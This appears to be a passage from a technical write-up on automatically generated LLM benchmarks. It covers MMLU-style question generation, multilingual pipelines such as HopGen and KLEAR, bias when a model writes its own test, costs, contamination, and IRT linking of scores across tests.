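YourBench generated new multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style from a few Wikipedia pages for each of seven MMLU subjects. This cost less than $15 in total and took under five minutes per subject. Eight models then answered both the original and the new questions. The models ranked in the same order on both sets by average score over the seven subjects, a Spearman correlation of 1. However, the correlation was only 0.30 across the 56 combinations of model and subject.

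Despite the low figure, the generated test had good ranking fidelity within each subject. The Spearman correlation between its ranking of models and the original test's, calculated from the published scores, is 0.81 in astronomy, 0.88 in social science, 0.92 in virology and 0.93 in world religions. Its diagnostic fidelity was poor because the two tests differed in which subjects were harder. Qwen2.5-72B scored 91% in social science and 56% in virology on the original questions, but 52% and 65% on the generated ones. A developer looking for the model's weaker subject would pick virology from the original test and social science from the generated one.

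These scores also contradict the team's claim that the generated questions are consistently harder. In virology, seven of the eight models did better on the generated questions than on the originals.

The perfect ranking by average score is encouraging, but the models ranged from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, to Qwen2.5-72B, so many pairs were easy to order. Agreement on the ranking also doesn't prove that the questions are sound. Suppose 15% of the questions are faulty and every model gets a quarter of those right by luck. A model that scores 80% on the sound questions then scores 72% overall, and one that scores 70% on them scores 63% overall, so the faulty questions don't change the order.

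### Generated tests in other languages

The MMLU comparison was in English. In another language, the program that compares sentence meanings has to handle that language, and the generator has to write it naturally. If passages are limited to the same number of tokens in every language, some languages also get much shorter passages.

An early multilingual example, Futurepedia, required a lot of human work. *Not All Languages are Equal* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) built this test from Wikipedia articles in eight languages. GPT-4o turned facts from a linked database into questions and answers. The team then moved all dates to between 2124 and 2200 and replaced the names in the articles with invented ones, so that a model had to read the article instead of answering from memory. Three experts per language reviewed the results, each checking 20 entries a day, and the final set has 197 parallel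 documents. If every expert checked every entry, the review took about 240 working days in total.

Because the documents are parallel, Wu and colleagues could compare languages directly. They measured the share of three-character sequences from the correct answer that appeared in the model's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73% in English and 33% in Arabic.

Newer pipelines leave more of the checking to models. *DocSkill* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents HopGen, which writes questions about long documents in ten languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Filipino. GPT-5.6 Sol first summarises every page and looks for pages with related content, while a text-recognition program extracts the text, tables and other elements. The model then writes a question in the document's language that requires evidence from at least two pages. In a separate run, the same model checks the answer, the evidence,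 the language and whether the question needs evidence from more than one page. HopGen produced MMHop-DocBench, a dataset of 60,000 questions on documents that average 68 pages.

Annotators who knew the languages audited 1,200 of these questions, and 95.3% met all the criteria. The overall result is good, but the audit covered only 120 questions per language. If all 56 failures were in Burmese, nearly half of the audited Burmese questions would be faulty.

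Scores on MMHop-DocBench vary widely between languages. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the pages directly, it answered 26% of the questions correctly in English, 15% in Tamil and 7% in Burmese. The questions aren't parallel, so harder documents or worse questions could explain part of the gap. The marking program compares each answer with a reference text, so it may also reject correct answers that are worded differently. This may be one reason human experts scored only 62% on a sample of the test, even though the audit found nearly all the questions sound.

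*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for Korean, shows in more detail what automatic checks miss. It started from existing exam questions instead of documents, in order to test whether models can apply the knowledge those questions require. GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules behind each exam question, then wrote new questions that relied only on those facts and rules but made them harder to apply. GPT-5.5 also checked each new question against eleven criteria. A question passed only if it met all eleven and a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. GPT-5.5 could revise each failed question once.

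| Stage | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Generated | 1,964 |
| Passed the automatic checks, including after revision | 623 |
| Checked by native speakers | 301 |
| Passed without changes | 252 |
| Passed after repair | 35 |
| Final test | 287 |

The native speakers found defects in 49 of the 301 questions (16%), all of which had passed every automatic check. The most common defect was that the question was hard to read.

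Kim and colleagues also measured how well a model can judge Korean questions. GPT-5.4 rated how much a question requires the test taker to apply knowledge, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the model also received a worked solution. But the solutions lowered agreement on how specialised the required knowledge was, from 0.67 to 0.56. The study has no English comparison, so these results may not be due to the language. Testers should still compare a judge's ratings with those of native speakers before relying on the judge.

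A pipeline that starts from documents also needs enough documents in each language. *VisR-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models find and use information in long documents, has questions that GPT-4o wrote in 15 languages other than English. It included a language only if its collection had more than 500 documents in that language, and 12 of the 15 are European. *WorldBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, relies more on people. They write the starting scenarios, a model expands these into tasks, and annotators who know the language and culture filter and revise the results. This approach could work for a language with few digital documents, but the seven languages in *WorldBench* are all widely spoken.

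### Bias towards the model that wrote the test

A model may do unusually well on a test that it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best. The bias is a model's rank on its own test minus its rank on the others' tests:

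| Model | Rank on its own test | Rank on the others' tests | Bias | Bias with independent scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | −0.55 | −0.09 |

Every model ranked itself first. A separate program scored the translations for the last column, so any remaining bias there comes from the texts. The texts account for most of GPT-4.1's bias but little of Claude's, which came mainly from how Claude scored the translations.

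The texts cause bias because a model that knows a language poorly repeats the same few patterns, which it can translate well. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's were highly repetitive, and the models translated their own repetitive texts better than competing models did. Three open-weight models couldn't write good enough test material in low-resource languages. Gemini showed no bias in Kurdish, which has more digital text than the other three languages. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

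When questions have an answer key, errors in the key are another source of bias. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' scores on tests the models had generated with their scores on human-made tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. In mathematics, this ratio was 0.10 higher on a model's own test, or about 6 percentage points if the average score is 60%. Wrong answer keys caused about two thirds of the bias in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key often gives the same answer when it takes the test, so it gains a point that a model with the right answer loses.

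Yuan, Li and colleagues propose a method in which several generator models reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys. The final test takes fewer questions from generators whose results disagree with the combined test. This raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83. Using several generators may help less in a language that they all know poorly, because they could agree on a wrong answer.

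YourBench also uses several models to write questions, but HopGen and KLEAR rely on OpenAI models for both writing and checking. On MMHop-DocBench, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.3 to 1.0 points in all three set-ups that used these models. On KLEAR's hardest questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 82%. These leads may reflect real ability, and KLEAR may also be biased against OpenAI models, since it kept only questions that an OpenAI model got wrong. A tester comparing models from different companies should use a generator unrelated to any of them, or have each company's model write an equal share of the questions.

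### What a fresh test costs

At $2 per subject, generating a test on seven subjects in 29 languages would cost about $400, if other languages cost the same as English. Building and testing MMLU-ProX, a much larger benchmark, cost close to $80,000. But its translations can be used for years, while each generated test needs a new human review. At the Futurepedia experts' pace of 20 entries a day, one person would take about 30 working days to check 588 questions in a single language.

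Generating a test doesn't make it cheaper to run models on it. If the test is as large as MMLU-ProX-Lite, one run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs $682, as in the earlier example. Open questions add the cost of judging. If a judge compares every pair of ten models in both orders, it makes 90 comparisons per question, or almost 53,000 for 588 questions in one language.

A generated test also doesn't stay unseen once it is published. YourBench released over 7,000 documents published after 1 March 2025, along with more than 150,000 questions and answers based on them, and models trained later may have seen both. Testers who want to keep using generated questions have to keep them private.

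### Comparing scores from different tests

Replacing a benchmark's questions makes it hard to compare new scores with old ones. If one model scored 70% on last year's test and a newer model scores 65% on this year's, the newer model may be worse or the new test may be harder. Part of the gap may also be chance, since the two models answered different questions.

The simplest solution is to run last year's model on this year's test. This is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, and expensive if there are many old models. The alternative is to put some of the same questions in both tests, a method known in educational testing as *linking*.

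For example, suppose both tests contain a set of questions with a known difficulty of 0 under the Rasch model. A new model gets 73% of them right, so its ability is 1. It gets 50% of the new questions right, so their difficulty is also 1. Last year's model had an ability of 0.5, which gives it a 38% chance of answering one of the new questions correctly. The tester can therefore estimate its score on the new questions without running it on them. In practice, estimating the new questions' difficulty precisely requires answers from many models.

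In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) applied linking to a growing collection of benchmarks. They fitted an IRT model with several abilities to the first dataset and chose anchor items from it, much as *tinyBenchmarks* does. The anchor items represent similar items in their own dataset and link it to later ones. When a new dataset is added, a set of source models answers it. The program estimates the new items' parameters but keeps those of the old anchor items fixed, so the scale doesn't move and earlier ability estimates remain valid. It then chooses anchor items for the new dataset in the same way. To evaluate a new model, the tester runs it on the anchor items only and predicts its scores on all the datasets.

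They tested this on 395 models and six English datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, adding one dataset at a time. With 100 anchor items per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 points on average, and the error didn't build up as the collection grew. Re-estimating all the parameters at every step cost more and was no more accurate. The table gives Spearman correlations with the full ranking:

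| Items per dataset | Random sample | Fixed parameters | All parameters re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In a second experiment, they treated MMLU's 57 subjects as separate datasets. With 10 items per subject, linking ranked the 428 models slightly better than random sampling did (0.72 compared with 0.68), but not with 25 or more. A random sample is therefore enough if the tester can run every model on it. Linking is more useful when old models have never answered the new questions.

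The main cost is running the source models. On the leaderboard datasets, predictions became reliable only with about 100 source models, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Running 100 models on a new test with 588 questions in 29 languages would cost about $68,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, or less with smaller models. Running ten old models on the new test at the same price would cost only $6,820. Linking saves money if there are many old models to compare or if the source models' answers already exist.

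The shared questions also have to stay secret. If they leak, contamination becomes a problem again, even if every other question is new. Newer models will do better on the shared questions than their ability allows, so the tester will overestimate those models and may conclude that the new questions are harder than they are. To reduce the risk, a tester can replace a few shared questions at a time and check whether any has suddenly become easier relative to the rest.

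Habba and colleagues linked English datasets only. In a multilingual test, it is safest to link each language's test to earlier tests in the same language, because translation can change a question's difficulty. Using 100 shared questions per language adds $116 to the cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra in 29 languages. Linking within each language would show whether models are improving in Swahili, for example, but not how their Swahili compares with their English.
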